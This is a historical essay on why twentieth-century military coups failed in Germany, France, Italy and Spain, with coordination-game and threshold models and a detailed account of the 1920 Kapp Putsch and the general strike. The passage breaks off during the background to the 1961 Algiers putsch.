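# Why coups failed in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, 1920–1981, and how far they depended on human refusal

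## What a coup needs from other people

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by people within or close to the state, usually soldiers, to take over its executive. Between 1920 and 1981 soldiers in four European democracies tried to seize power or redirect it, and none of them kept it. In March 1920 troops marched into Berlin and made a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor in what became known as the Kapp Putsch. "Putsch" is the German word for a failed or minority coup. In April 1961 four retired French generals took control of Algiers, which France still ruled. In Italy the head of the Carabinieri, the country's militarised police, drew up a plan for mass arrests in 1964, called the Piano Solo. In December 1970 Junio Valerio Borghese, a former Italian naval commander, gathered armed men in Rome one night and called them off before morning. On 23 February 1981 a lieutenant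 colonel of the Spanish Civil Guard held parliament at gunpoint overnight in Madrid, which Spaniards call 23-F.

All these plotters needed cooperation from people who had not joined them, and some of those people refused. Human refusal here means any such decision to withhold cooperation, whether by a conscript, a typist, a general or a king. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much of the failure these refusals explain and whose refusals mattered.

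### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the article behind a widely used dataset, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the sitting chief executive. This definition excludes revolutions, which are driven by a mass of people outside the state. Student protests helped to end Syngman Rhee's rule in South Korea in 1960, for example, but nobody inside the government had tried to take it over. The definition also excludes rebellions in civil wars, where the rebels need have no tie to the government and expect to fight. A coup requires no deaths, and most are bloodless, although some have started civil wars.

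In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, an incumbent seizes powers that the constitution denies him. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list of candidate coups, although the word "coup" once referred to acts by rulers. *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Gabriel Naudé, who used it in 1639 for the bold and lawless acts of princes, and people still applied it to Napoleon III's dissolution of the French National Assembly in 1851. Self-coups need to be separated from other coups in a study of refusal because an incumbent already sits at the top of the chain of command, so officials who carry on as usual are helping him. Plotters who attack an incumbent need at least some people to change what they do.

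Military pressure is harder to classify. When Argentine officers forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, Powell and Thyne did not call it a coup, because Frondizi himself stayed in office. A soft coup is a borderline case, because the military threat is real but the change of government takes a constitutional form, such as a vote in parliament. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have sometimes invented them. By that rule the Piano Solo, which never got beyond planning, is not a coup attempt, and Borghese's night is a marginal one. Both still belong in a study of refusal, since an abandoned plan may show whom the plotters expected to refuse.

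Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. None of the attempts in the four countries lasted a week.

### Whose cooperation, and how soon

In 1968 Edward Luttwak, the strategist who wrote the best-known handbook on the subject, defined a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to displace the government from the rest. The second step is difficult because plotters who have seized their first buildings control only some rooms, some streets and the soldiers who came with them, while other people still run the rest of the state.

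Coup plotters first need their own troops to obey, within minutes, because an officer loses his power as soon as his soldiers refuse to fire or move. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) says that the leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 called off their attack on the Russian parliament because they were almost certain that their men would disobey. Within hours, plotters also need the support of other commanders, who usually have far more men than the plotters do. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the army. Broadcasters and telephone operators matter in those same hours because they control what each commander learns about the others.

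The remaining groups work more slowly. Power-station crews, waterworks staff and railway workers can make a capital unlivable in a day or two. Officials can decline to draft, sign or pass on orders, though the effect may take days to reach anyone outside the ministries. Banks matter when the soldiers' pay falls due. Plotters also look for a head of state, parliament, court or other source of legality, because a lawful-looking order protects officials who obey it from later prosecution. Orbach describes how junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936 and found some sympathy among senior generals, until the emperor explicitly ordered the army to put them down.

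Because of this order, a coup that collapses overnight ends before the people who run the banks and power stations have to choose whether to cooperate. Historians therefore don't know what part they would have played, and it would be a mistake to credit them with the coup's failure or to call them irrelevant.

The two main explanations of why coups fail focus on different people on this list. Mass noncooperation is refusal by large numbers of ordinary people, such as strikers, junior officials or conscripts, to work for or obey those who have seized power. Elite defection is refusal by commanders, senior officials or political leaders whose support the plotters had expected or needed. Tokyo in 1936 is a fairly clear case of elite defection. Turkey in July 2016 looks more like mass noncooperation, as crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, though Orbach notes that all the major opposition parties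 also denounced the coup. The two are often mixed because each can encourage the other. A general who doubts that his conscripts will follow him has a reason to defect before any of them has refused, and a strike call has more influence when a minister's name is on it. Deciding between the explanations therefore requires knowing who acted first and what they expected of the others, not just how many refused on each side.

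A commander who stands aside, keeping his regiment in barracks and fighting for neither side, hurts whichever side needs his regiment. If the plotters hold one city and must win over the other garrisons, his inaction hurts them. If they already hold the ministries and the government needs troops to remove them, it protects them. In Tokyo, the generals' wish to avoid a battle in the city centre gave the rebels three days. In Moscow, the parliament survived because soldiers were expected to be unwilling to attack it. A commander who is waiting to see which side will win may look exactly like one who stands aside on principle, which makes it hard to judge some of the Spanish captains general, the commanders of the military regions, in 1981.

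### The coup as a coordination game

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of coups centres on fence-sitters. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana, and on data about attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They said they considered their own interest and the safety of their men, and joined the side more likely to win. Singh therefore disagreed with an older view of a coup as an election among officers, who choose the side they agree with. He also argued that the two sides in a coup hold back from fighting, because they belong to the same army and want to govern the country rather than wreck it, and that the losers tend to surrender or flee. This was his objection to another older view, which Orbach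 associates with Luttwak, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side.

Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted by Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. Each person's choice therefore depends on what they expect everyone else to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, his formal version uses the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two people prefer different options but would both rather choose the same one than choose differently.

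An invented example shows how an officer's choice can depend on what he expects his colleague to do. One officer favours the coup and the other favours the government. Each scores 2 if both end up on his preferred side, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split and fight. Let *p* be the chance, in an officer's view, that his colleague will join the coup. The officer who favours the government expects a score of *p* if he joins and 2(1 − *p*) if he stays loyal, so he joins if *p* is above two thirds. The officer who favours the coup expects 2*p* if he joins and 1 − *p* if he stays loyal, so he joins if *p* is above one third. Both therefore join if they think the chance is 80 per cent, and both stay loyal if they think it is 20 per cent, whichever side they prefer.

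When more than two officers are involved, the same reasoning gives each one a threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Suppose that, of ten commanders, the first will move alone, so his threshold is 0. The second will move once he sees one other man move, the third once he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each move then triggers the next, until all ten have joined the coup.

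If the second commander is a little more cautious and waits for two others, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first commander moves and nobody follows him, because each of the others waits for at least two rebels before joining. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but it reduces the number of rebels from ten to one.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for everyone to join. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or lower. The second set of commanders fails this at *L* = 1, because only one man has a threshold of 1 or lower. A historian who studied that army afterwards would take the nine generals who stayed out to be loyal, but most of them would have joined if enough others had. Granovetter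 warned that it is hazardous to infer individuals' wishes from the outcome.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko modelled groups of 100 in which each member sometimes joined too early or held back too long, and found that a little of this randomness made the outcome depend less on any one missing person. The effect was stronger in larger groups. They did not study coups, but their result suggests that one man's caution matters more among a dozen commanders than among a hundred thousand strikers. Strikers and conscripts also have thresholds. For example, the first conscript to refuse an order runs a much greater risk of court martial than the thousandth.

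So far each commander could see what the others had done, but on the first night of a coup he usually has to guess. Suppose a plotter rings a commander whose threshold is 2 and tells him that two others have already joined. The commander has good reason to doubt the caller, and he cannot learn from the call what his colleagues have heard. If the same claim goes out on the radio, he knows that they have heard it, and that they know he has. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh took much of his argument about it from Michael Chwe. Even a commander who doubts the announcement will join if he thinks enough of the others will act on it.

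That can be enough in the stalled army, where one commander has moved. If the radio reports that two have, and both men with a threshold of 2 take the report as a guide to what the rest will do, they join, which makes three, and the coup spreads to ten. Singh calls turning a false report into a true one in this way "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book. On WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh summed up the message of such a broadcast as "we have already succeeded".

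A government can also use broadcasts to convince people that a coup is failing. During the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, many officers at first believed that the whole army had joined. After Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even men who had supported the plot began to abandon it. Holding a station helps plotters much less if they cannot silence the other side. The Turkish rebels of 2016 captured a major television channel and broadcast from it, but President Erdoğan still reached the nation through an aide's iPhone.

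Singh also claimed that ideology does not matter in a military coup, and that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers. Orbach disputes both claims. The July plotters needed Hitler dead because everyone assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived, and the Japanese emperor's word was decisive because officers thought him divine. The two-officer game at least partly supports Orbach, since sympathy for the coup lowered one officer's requirement from two thirds to one third. Sutton doubts a more basic assumption, that officers will put avoiding bloodshed within the army ahead of their own convictions. If enough of them would rather fight than match the others' choice, a coup is a battle after all. Singh's statistics start in 1950, thirty years after the Kapp Putsch, so they cannot settle the question for Germany.

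### How old and how rich the four democracies were

The label "advanced democracy" fits Germany, France, Italy and Spain today, but it is misleading for most of them at the time of the coup attempts. The incomes below are estimates for the years nearest to each attempt by the Maddison Project, a group of scholars who reconstruct long-run economic history. They are in international dollars at 2011 prices. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that this unit adjusts for inflation and differences in living costs.

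| Attempt | Age of the democracy | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 1920 | 16 months from the founding of the republic, 7 from its constitution | $5,815 (1913), $6,457 (1929) |
| France, April 1961 | two and a half years under the Fifth Republic's constitution | $11,792 (1960) |
| Italy, 1964 and December 1970 | 16 and nearly 23 years under the republican constitution | $9,430 (1960), $16,950 (1973) |
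| Spain, February 1981 | under four years from the first free election, just over two from the constitution | $11,638 (1973), $21,522 (1995) |

Germany in 1920 was poorer than the table suggests, because war and defeat had pushed income below its 1913 level. Income per person in France in 1960 was about two thirds of the American level that year, and slightly below Egypt's in 2018. These countries were industrial or industrialising fast and had large civil services, but they were not rich by later standards.

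Only France had a long democratic record, going back to the 1870s with a break under the Vichy regime, and even there the constitution was new. An army revolt in Algiers had helped to bring down the previous republic in 1958. According to Singh, officers judge a coup's chances partly by how earlier ones turned out, and the French generals of 1961 had seen one succeed three years before. The Spanish officers of 1981 had built their careers under Franco, who came to power through a military rising that began in 1936. No officer in either country could assume that his colleagues would side with the government.

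## Germany, March 1920: the Kapp Putsch, the general strike and the officials

The Treaty of Versailles came into force on 10 January 1920 and required Germany to shrink its armed forces. *März 1920* (Friedmann 2020) gives the limits as 15,000 men for the navy by 10 March and 100,000 for the army by 10 April. Early in 1919 the regular army, the Reichswehr, had about 350,000 men. More than 250,000 others belonged to the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of soldiers back from the war. The governing Social Democrats had used the Freikorps against communist risings and now had to dissolve them.

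One of these units was the Ehrhardt Brigade, about 5,000 men under the naval officer Hermann Ehrhardt, with barracks at Döberitz, just west of Berlin. Gustav Noske, the Social Democratic defence minister, ordered it dissolved on 29 February. The men were indignant because they had expected to stay together until the end of May, according to *Das Kappsche Abenteuer*, which the historian Fritz Kern finished in Berlin on 24 March, a week after the putsch collapsed. On 1 March General Walther von Lüttwitz, the commander of the regular troops in and around Berlin, promised the men at a parade that the brigade would survive.

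### What Lüttwitz and Kapp wanted

Lüttwitz's quarrel with the government began over the army. On 10 March he visited the president, Friedrich Ebert, and demanded that the brigade stay. He also wanted early elections, non-party experts in several ministries, the dismissal of General Walther Reinhardt, who headed the army, and the supreme command for himself. Ebert and Noske refused. Historians disagree about whether they removed him from command that day. Mährle's centenary article, *Reichswehr gegen Reichswehr?*, says they did. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, says they only urged him to resign, and sees this as astonishing weakness towards the army. Either way, Lüttwitz now had to go quietly or act. According to Friedmann, he drove to Döberitz the same evening, and Ehrhardt told him the brigade could march within 48 hours.

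Wolfgang Kapp, who ran the agricultural credit banks of East Prussia, wanted to replace the government altogether. He had links with a small group inside a nationalist society, the Nationale Vereinigung, whose leading figure was a dismissed captain, Waldemar Pabst. Kern says this group had discussed a coup since the summer of 1919 but meant to wait for a communist rising, which it expected in the summer of 1920. Lüttwitz's quarrel with Noske brought the date forward by months, because the plotters would lose the only troops they could rely on if the brigade dissolved.

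A government could have met most of Lüttwitz's demands and still governed, and several parties already wanted the early elections he called for. Kapp left much less room for a bargain because he meant to be chancellor. Kern thought the plotters' only chance of a tolerable outcome was to use the surprise of the coup to win concessions within 24 hours and hand power to an interim committee. He argued that this could have worked only if Kapp had never called himself chancellor.

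The plotters also knew that the leaders of the parliamentary right opposed them. Oskar Hergt and Rudolf Heinze, who led the two right-wing parties, met Lüttwitz on 4 March and warned him against a conflict with the government. Hergt repeated the warning on 9 March. Both men expected to gain from the next election and feared that a putsch would ruin their chances.

### The night of 12–13 March

The brigade set out for Berlin at about 10 p.m. on Friday 12 March, with orders to break any resistance ruthlessly. Two generals drove out to meet it. In Kern's account, they found Ehrhardt asleep, as he had sent his men off and then lain down for an hour. He improvised five conditions and said he would wait until seven in the morning for the government's answer. He told them he couldn't wait longer because the rising was starting in thirty places across Germany at once. He was wrong about that, as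 some of the officers who had agreed to join never moved.

Noske called his senior commanders together in the small hours. He had perhaps 2,000 men in the government quarter, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*, and wanted to use them. Arnold Brecht, a senior Chancellery official, wrote in his memoirs (1966) that Noske was ready to lie in wait in the Tiergarten park with one company and some machine guns. Noske asked which of the generals would go with him to the Berlin troops and urge them to resist.

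General Hans von Seeckt answered first. He headed the Truppenamt, which served as a general staff after the Treaty of Versailles banned the real one. Most histories quote his answer as "Reichswehr does not fire on Reichswehr". Mährle says nobody at the meeting used those exact words, although Seeckt did argue along those lines. The wording also varies among writers who quote the line. Tagesspiegel (2020) has "troops do not fire on troops", and Schneider adds that Seeckt put it "this way or similarly". Brecht's version is hearsay, because he reached the Chancellery only as the later cabinet meeting was breaking up. Kern was not there either, but he wrote within a fortnight from what participants told him. In his version, Seeckt said he thought it out of the question that the troops could be brought to fire on their sister unit.

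The famous sentence states a rule for soldiers to follow, while Kern's version is a prediction of what they would do. In Mährle's reconstruction, the generals had reasons of both kinds. Most of them thought armed resistance had very little chance, because there were hardly any reliable troops near Berlin. They also feared that a battle would split the army and undo its rebuilding. There were already reports that some of the security police, a militarised force on which Noske was relying, were fraternising with the brigade. The generals' refusal was an elite defection from the government, and it rested partly on an untested guess that ordinary soldiers would refuse as well.

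Reinhardt disagreed. He wanted to keep to the strict order he had given that day to fire on the rebels, and Ulrich Rauscher, the government's press chief, supported him. A major on Noske's staff thought it would not come to a fight but advised rejecting the ultimatum anyway, hoping the plotters would lose their nerve. By Kern's account, Noske said he would like to turn his revolver on himself. Reinhardt resigned when he found no support, and Seeckt later took his place at the head of the army.

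The cabinet met at four and decided almost at once to leave the city rather than negotiate. The order to fire no longer had a purpose, so the government withdrew it, forbade resistance and sent the Berlin troops back to barracks. The soldiers who let the brigade pass at dawn were therefore obeying a lawful order, which their own generals had made almost unavoidable. Ebert, the chancellor Gustav Bauer and most of the ministers left soon after six, and the brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate within ten minutes. The vice-chancellor, Eugen Schiffer, stayed with a few others.

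Ehrhardt let the ministers escape by waiting until seven, and he is said to have regretted it. The plotters later explained that they could have caught the ministers earlier only by sending patrols into the city while the order to fire was still in force. Kern believed that the escape alone was enough to doom the putsch, because it left a lawful government free for officials and commanders to answer to. He added that arresting the ministers would only have delayed the failure, because other governments would have formed elsewhere in Germany.

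### From Saturday to Thursday

On Saturday 13 March Kapp made himself chancellor and Lüttwitz took over the defence ministry. In a proclamation quoted in Hesselbarth's study of the strike in Thuringia, they announced that the existing government had "ceased to exist". The old imperial colours flew over the ministries. Kern saw middle-class Berliners come into the centre in some excitement, but they found no one to tell them what had happened. By midday he could see that the plotters had no cabinet, no plan for dealing with a general strike and hardly any means of influencing opinion. Every well-known right-wing politician they approached turned them down.

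The ministers meanwhile reached Dresden, where they expected protection from the regional commander, General Georg Maercker. Brecht, who had followed by train, found that Maercker would neither work with Kapp nor back Ebert unconditionally. Maercker offered to mediate, but Ebert refused to authorise him. Maercker also had an order from Berlin to take the ministers into "protective custody". They left for Stuttgart by the night train. Brecht says that over coffee at a station, someone suggested having a military unit meet them in Stuttgart with music. They telegraphed to request one, then cancelled when someone wondered whether the unit might arrest them. The Stuttgart garrison turned out to be loyal.

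On Saturday people in Berlin generally believed that the whole army stood behind Kapp. Reports from the provinces began to correct this belief on Sunday 14 March. That morning two Prussian ministers brought Kapp an ultimatum from the trade unions, which threatened an official general strike unless he resigned by three in the afternoon. Kern says Kapp went through "hours of weakness" that day, once he understood that he could not form a government and that the senior civil service was against him. The people around him encouraged him with rumours that the unions or the far left might join his cabinet.

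On Monday 15 March the strike covered the country and talks began in Berlin. Schiffer, whom Kapp had detained on Saturday and released the next day, negotiated alongside Hergt, Gustav Stresemann of the German People's Party and other politicians of the centre and right. They now regarded Bolshevism as the greater danger and wanted to win the officers back and let Kapp and Lüttwitz appear to resign voluntarily. They offered new elections, a changed cabinet and an amnesty. Some Social Democrats who had stayed in Berlin supported the offer. Friedmann stresses that Schiffer made it without backing from Ebert or Bauer, and Brecht records that the ministers in Stuttgart all agreed not to negotiate with Kapp.

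Kapp gave up on Wednesday 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to go on alone as a military dictator, but his commanders would not follow him, and they suggested to Schiffer that Seeckt take command of the army. Schiffer appointed Seeckt and accepted Lüttwitz's resignation in Ebert's name, without instructions from Ebert. On Thursday the brigade marched out of Berlin, singing and carrying its flags. When bystanders at the Brandenburg Gate booed, the soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd. Schneider puts the toll at 12 dead and 30 badly wounded.

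### The strike

The call for a general strike went out before Kapp had reached the Chancellery. As the ministers came down the stairs that morning, Rauscher handed Brecht the text and asked him to pass it to the newspapers, which Brecht did. It called on workers to cut off the plotters' air: "No hand may move any more!" At the end were the names of the Social Democratic members of the government, in Rauscher's handwriting. The ministers from the other coalition parties did not sign. According to Kern, the cabinet had discussed a strike and decided nothing, and Ebert and Noske later said that they had not authorised Rauscher to use their names.

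Other organisations followed over the next three days, as Friedmann and Schneider describe.

| Who called for the strike | When |
|---|---|
| Social Democratic ministers and party executive | 13 March, morning |
| Independent Social Democrats, the larger party to their left | 13 March, morning |
| The main trade union federation and the white-collar federation | 13 March, afternoon |
| Communist Party | 14 March |
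| Christian trade unions | 15 March |
| Civil servants' federation | 16 March |

The Communists had at first declared that workers would not "lift a finger" for a government whose Freikorps had killed Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, the party's founders. They changed their minds after their chairman, Paul Levi, whom Noske was holding in custody, intervened. Many members of the Christian unions and the civil servants' federation had stopped work before their leaders told them to. No single body ran the strike. Local committees formed in most towns, and parties that refused to work together in Berlin served together on them.

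The usual figure for participation is 12 million, but Friedmann gives it for the whole period from 13 to 21 March. The strike continued after Kapp's fall with new aims, including the punishment of the plotters and the nationalisation of key industries, so the figure does not show how many people were on strike while he was in office. Some places stopped work on the afternoon of Saturday 13 March. On Sunday the strike was mainly in Berlin, and most factories and offices would have been closed anyway. Kapp resigned on Wednesday, so the strike at full strength had lasted about two and a half working days.

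In Berlin, trains, trams and buses stopped, the post did not arrive, nobody worked the telephone exchanges and no newspapers came out. By Monday electricity, gas and water had also failed, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. Brecht's brother had expected this. He said he would fill the bathtub when Brecht rang him at half past six on Saturday morning and asked what he would do in the last half-hour before the putsch.

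Losing communications probably hurt the plotters more than the discomfort did. The journalist Sebastian Haffner, who was a boy in Berlin at the time and later wrote a history of the revolution, described Kapp's government as having its sinews and vocal cords cut. It could reach even nearby garrisons only by courier. Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, then withdrew the threat. Haffner says that none of these announcements got beyond the government quarter. In terms of the coordination game, Kapp had no newspapers through which to tell a hesitant commander in Hanover or Münster that everyone else was joining.

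The strike also silenced the lawful government. Haffner thought that after three days the government in Stuttgart was as powerless as Kapp's in Berlin, and that each controlled only its own anterooms. This was a bigger problem for Kapp because he needed people to change their allegiance quickly, while Ebert's ministers needed officials and commanders to go on recognising them.

The strikers also took risks. Freikorps soldiers fired on marches and groups of strikers in several towns. In the Ruhr, the strike grew into an armed workers' rising, which the army put down after the putsch ended.

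### Officials, rubber stamps and money

Brecht's memoir describes how officials in the Chancellery refused to cooperate. Left alone there before dawn, he remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he had all the Chancellery's metal stamps brought to him and put them in his overcoat. At seven o'clock Kapp and two companions walked in and asked the state secretary, Heinrich Albert, whether he was the former state secretary. Albert replied that he was the present one and told them to take off their hats. They did, and he then turned his back on them and went home through the garden.

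Later a man came into Brecht's room with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that he knew only Chancellor Bauer and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had sworn an oath to the Kaiser too, and had gone on to work for Ebert. Brecht replied that in 1918 the lawful chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, had told his officials to serve Ebert, but Ebert and Bauer had not told him to serve Kapp. He put on his coat, which still had the stamps in the pocket, and left.

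Brecht's argument depended on officials having a superior who was free and had not consented. He made this point himself by comparing 1920 with 1932 and 1933. In those later years the president appointed Franz von Papen and then Hitler as chancellor, and officials had no rival authority to obey.

*Kapp Putsch*, an encyclopaedia article, credits the missing stamps to Ebert's government as "a brilliant act of preventative sabotage". Brecht remembered the sabotage as his own idea, which came to him after the ministers had left, and he names no order that failed for want of a stamp. The same article says that Kapp's men needed three days to find someone to type their manifesto, but this is hard to reconcile with an appeal by Kapp, dated 13 March, that Mährle reproduces. Kern had heard instead that Pabst had the proclamation ready but forgot to send it out because he was taking his wife to safety.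 All these stories describe a badly prepared putsch, but only some of them involve anyone refusing to cooperate.

Brecht wrote that most state secretaries, the permanent heads of the federal and Prussian ministries, stayed loyal, and Schneider agrees that officials of both governments refused to follow Kapp. Other historians think that much of the upper civil service, which had made its career under the Kaiser, sympathised with the putsch and was waiting to see how it went. Both views may be true of the same people, because an official who stayed at home on Monday might have been defending the constitution, waiting to see who won, or unable to get to work without a tram, and Kapp would have seen only the absence. Refusal was much weaker east of the Elbe. Prussia later dismissed three provincial presidents, three district presidents and 88 county administrators for their readiness to follow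 the plotters.

The Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay the rebel soldiers' wages. Schneider and German History in Documents and Images each mention this in a single sentence without a date, so it is hard to say how much the refusal contributed to the coup's failure. The encyclopaedia article adds that Kapp then ordered Ehrhardt to take the money from the state treasury, and that Ehrhardt refused because he was an officer and not a bank robber. If the story is true, Kapp could not make Ehrhardt seize the money, even though Ehrhardt had been willing to march on the capital under arms. The brigade was still in good order when it left on Thursday, which suggests that missing pay had not yet broken its discipline.

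### Soldiers, sailors and police

The army's inaction both helped and hurt Kapp. In Berlin on Saturday morning, it allowed him to take the ministries. Afterwards, Kern reports, some members of the army command went home because they could not openly oppose the troops who controlled the city and did not want to serve under them. A retired general had to take over their work. Outside Berlin, the commands in East Prussia, Pomerania, Brandenburg and Silesia accepted Lüttwitz as minister. In most other districts the commanders declared for neither side, which left Kapp without their support even though many of them favoured the putsch.

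Kern gave much of the credit for this to Noske, who had won the senior officers away from Lüttwitz. He added that officers encouraged the government to hold out until Lüttwitz surrendered unconditionally. Kern was close to some of these officers and wanted to protect the army's reputation, so his account favours them. A commander who had kept quiet until Monday and then claimed to have been loyal throughout would have told him much the same thing.

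The navy's chief, Admiral Adolf von Trotha, sided with Kapp, announcing on 13 March that he had placed himself and the navy "at the disposal of the new government". Kern, who spoke to him that day, defends him. Trotha had tried to talk Ehrhardt out of marching, the cabinet had left without giving him instructions, and he believed that the navy would fall apart if he resigned. The government's order not to resist had led army generals to go home, but Trotha read it as permission to cooperate with whoever was in charge and stayed in his post.

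Many sailors did not follow him. At the Wilhelmshaven naval base men from the lower ranks arrested their officers, and in Kiel there was fighting with armed workers. In Berlin a battalion of army engineers also turned on its officers, and the security police, who had refused to defend the government on Friday night, called for Kapp to resign. Historians usually place the two Berlin refusals on 16 and 17 March, when the capital had been without transport and newspapers for days. By then an ordinary soldier could see that the putsch was failing. He may still have needed at least as many others to refuse before him as he had on Saturday, but far more people had now done so.

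### Which refusal came in time

Much of the disagreement about why the putsch failed reflects the writers' own loyalties. Schneider, who ran the archive of the Social Democratic Friedrich Ebert Foundation, writes that the unions saved democracy with the strike. Brecht, a civil servant, gave equal credit to the workers, the state secretaries and the "shallowness of the whole venture". Kern, who intensely disliked the strike, called Rauscher's appeal a crime against the German people and thought the conspiracy had collapsed almost by itself. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Government forced to flee Berlin* credits an "unlikely alliance of worker and functionary".

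The politicians of the right refused first. Hergt and Heinze had warned Lüttwitz more than a week before anyone called a strike, and their colleagues turned Kapp down on Saturday, so fear of the strike cannot be the main reason they refused. Albert and Brecht refused at about seven that morning, when most Berliners on their way to work did not yet know what had happened. By Sunday it was clear that much of the army would not declare for Kapp. All this happened before the strike had spread much beyond Berlin, which supports the view that Kapp was never likely to govern Germany. He had no ministers of any standing, few senior officials and only part of the army.

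However, an isolated government can still hold a capital for some time. On Sunday evening Kapp had 5,000 disciplined soldiers in Berlin, and the army's generals would not fire on them. Politicians who disliked his methods were about to offer him terms that included several of Lüttwitz's original demands. Kern claims that the putsch would have collapsed anyway, but he does not say when, or with what consequences. He preferred a quick settlement with the plotters that included an amnesty and early elections. I think something like that would have been the most likely outcome without the strike.

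The strike probably decided how soon Kapp fell and how few concessions he won for resigning. It took away his means of giving orders and changed what other powerful people were willing to do. Schiffer's negotiating partners wanted the affair over because they feared that a long strike would become a revolution, and the commanders who abandoned Lüttwitz on Wednesday faced the same strike. Members of the elite had also encouraged the strike. On Saturday, ministers who had escaped arrest left behind a strike call with their names on it. Mass noncooperation and elite defection reinforced each other, and the final defections came after the strike had taken hold.

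This makes the putsch an awkward case for Singh's view of civilians. He allows an exception for civilians who influence officers, as the strikers did, but 12 million people, or even half that number, are a large exception.

The far right seems to have blamed the army more than the workers. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic* reports that the far right gave up on further coups for as long as the Reichswehr remained neutral, and that secret societies turned to political murder instead. The plotters had watched the generals closely, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they may also have found it easier to blame their defeat on fellow officers than on striking tram drivers and typesetters.

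### Bavaria, where the army got its way

In Munich the army did bring down a government. On the night of 13–14 March, the Reichswehr commander there, General Arnold von Möhl, demanded that the Social Democratic state government set up an emergency regime, according to a passage by the historian Alan Bullock that Spartacus Educational quotes. Georg Escherich, who led the citizens' militia, and Gustav von Kahr, a senior official, joined him in the demand. The ministers refused and resigned, and the Bavarian parliament elected Kahr premier. He was still in office after Kapp had fled.

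This was a soft coup, and Möhl asked for much less than Kapp did. He wanted a different government in one state and did not try to lead it himself. He also had a conservative politician whom a parliament would accept, while Kapp had spent Saturday looking for one without success.

Workers went on strike in Munich too, and the cover of Schneider's study shows a crowd of them outside the main station on 15 March. By then the government they might have protected had already resigned. Bavaria therefore shows how little time there may be to organise a general strike against a soft coup, rather than that such a strike is useless.

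The ministers in Berlin and Munich both refused the army's demands. Ebert and Bauer then left Berlin but kept their offices, so Brecht could say that he already had a chancellor. The Bavarian ministers resigned. An official in Munich who kept working for the new premier was obeying a man elected by the Bavarian parliament, so he could not refuse on the grounds Brecht had used.

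## France, April 1961: the Generals' Putsch, de Gaulle's broadcast and the conscripts

In May 1958, the French army in Algeria revolted and forced a change of government in Paris. Like General von Möhl in Munich, it got what it wanted through a vote in parliament. Two of the four generals who led the 1961 putsch, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, had been among the commanders of the 1958 revolt.

Algeria was legally part of France. About a million European settlers lived there, just under a tenth of the population. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began an armed uprising for independence in November 1954. By 1961 France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria and very few in mainland France, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College.

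### The precedent of May 1958

The crisis of 1958 began when Pierre Pflimlin, about to become prime minister, spoke of negotiating with the FLN. Settlers seized the seat of government in Algiers on 13 May. As Grau recounts in *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists* (2016), the army joined the rioters in Committees of Public Safety and eventually threatened to invade the mainland. On 24 May paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica without resistance. Salan, then commander-in-chief in Algeria, demanded the return of Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, who had been out of office for twelve years.

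Pflimlin's ministers had little means of opposing them. Mitsuishi (2018), in *ドゴール「トランジスターの勝利」*, a day-by-day account of the later putsch, notes that the army did not obey the defence minister, the interior minister did not control the police, and the minister for Algeria could not go there. On 29 May President René Coty told parliament that he would resign unless it accepted de Gaulle as prime minister. It did, and in September voters approved a new constitution with a much stronger president.

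In 1958 the army asked for de Gaulle, whom much of parliament and the public already wanted, so politicians could give way and call the result a rescue. The army never had to carry out its threat against Paris, and officers could conclude that a revolt in Algiers and the fear of paratroopers landing near the capital were enough to change French policy. The plotters of 1961 had no such candidate. They also faced de Gaulle, who had emergency powers under his constitution, while the army in 1958 had faced a cabinet in its first days.

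### Why the generals rebelled

Grau traces the army's politics to its defeat in Indochina in 1954. Officers returning from that war developed a theory of "revolutionary war", in which victory goes to the side that organises the population. They believed the communists had beaten them with better techniques and that colonial rule had little to do with the defeat. Official military journals spread the theory, and the government let the army apply it in Algeria. Soldiers ran propaganda bureaus from 1955, and small teams settled in villages to organise building work, teach civic values and help the inhabitants defend themselves. To win people over, they promised the army would never leave.

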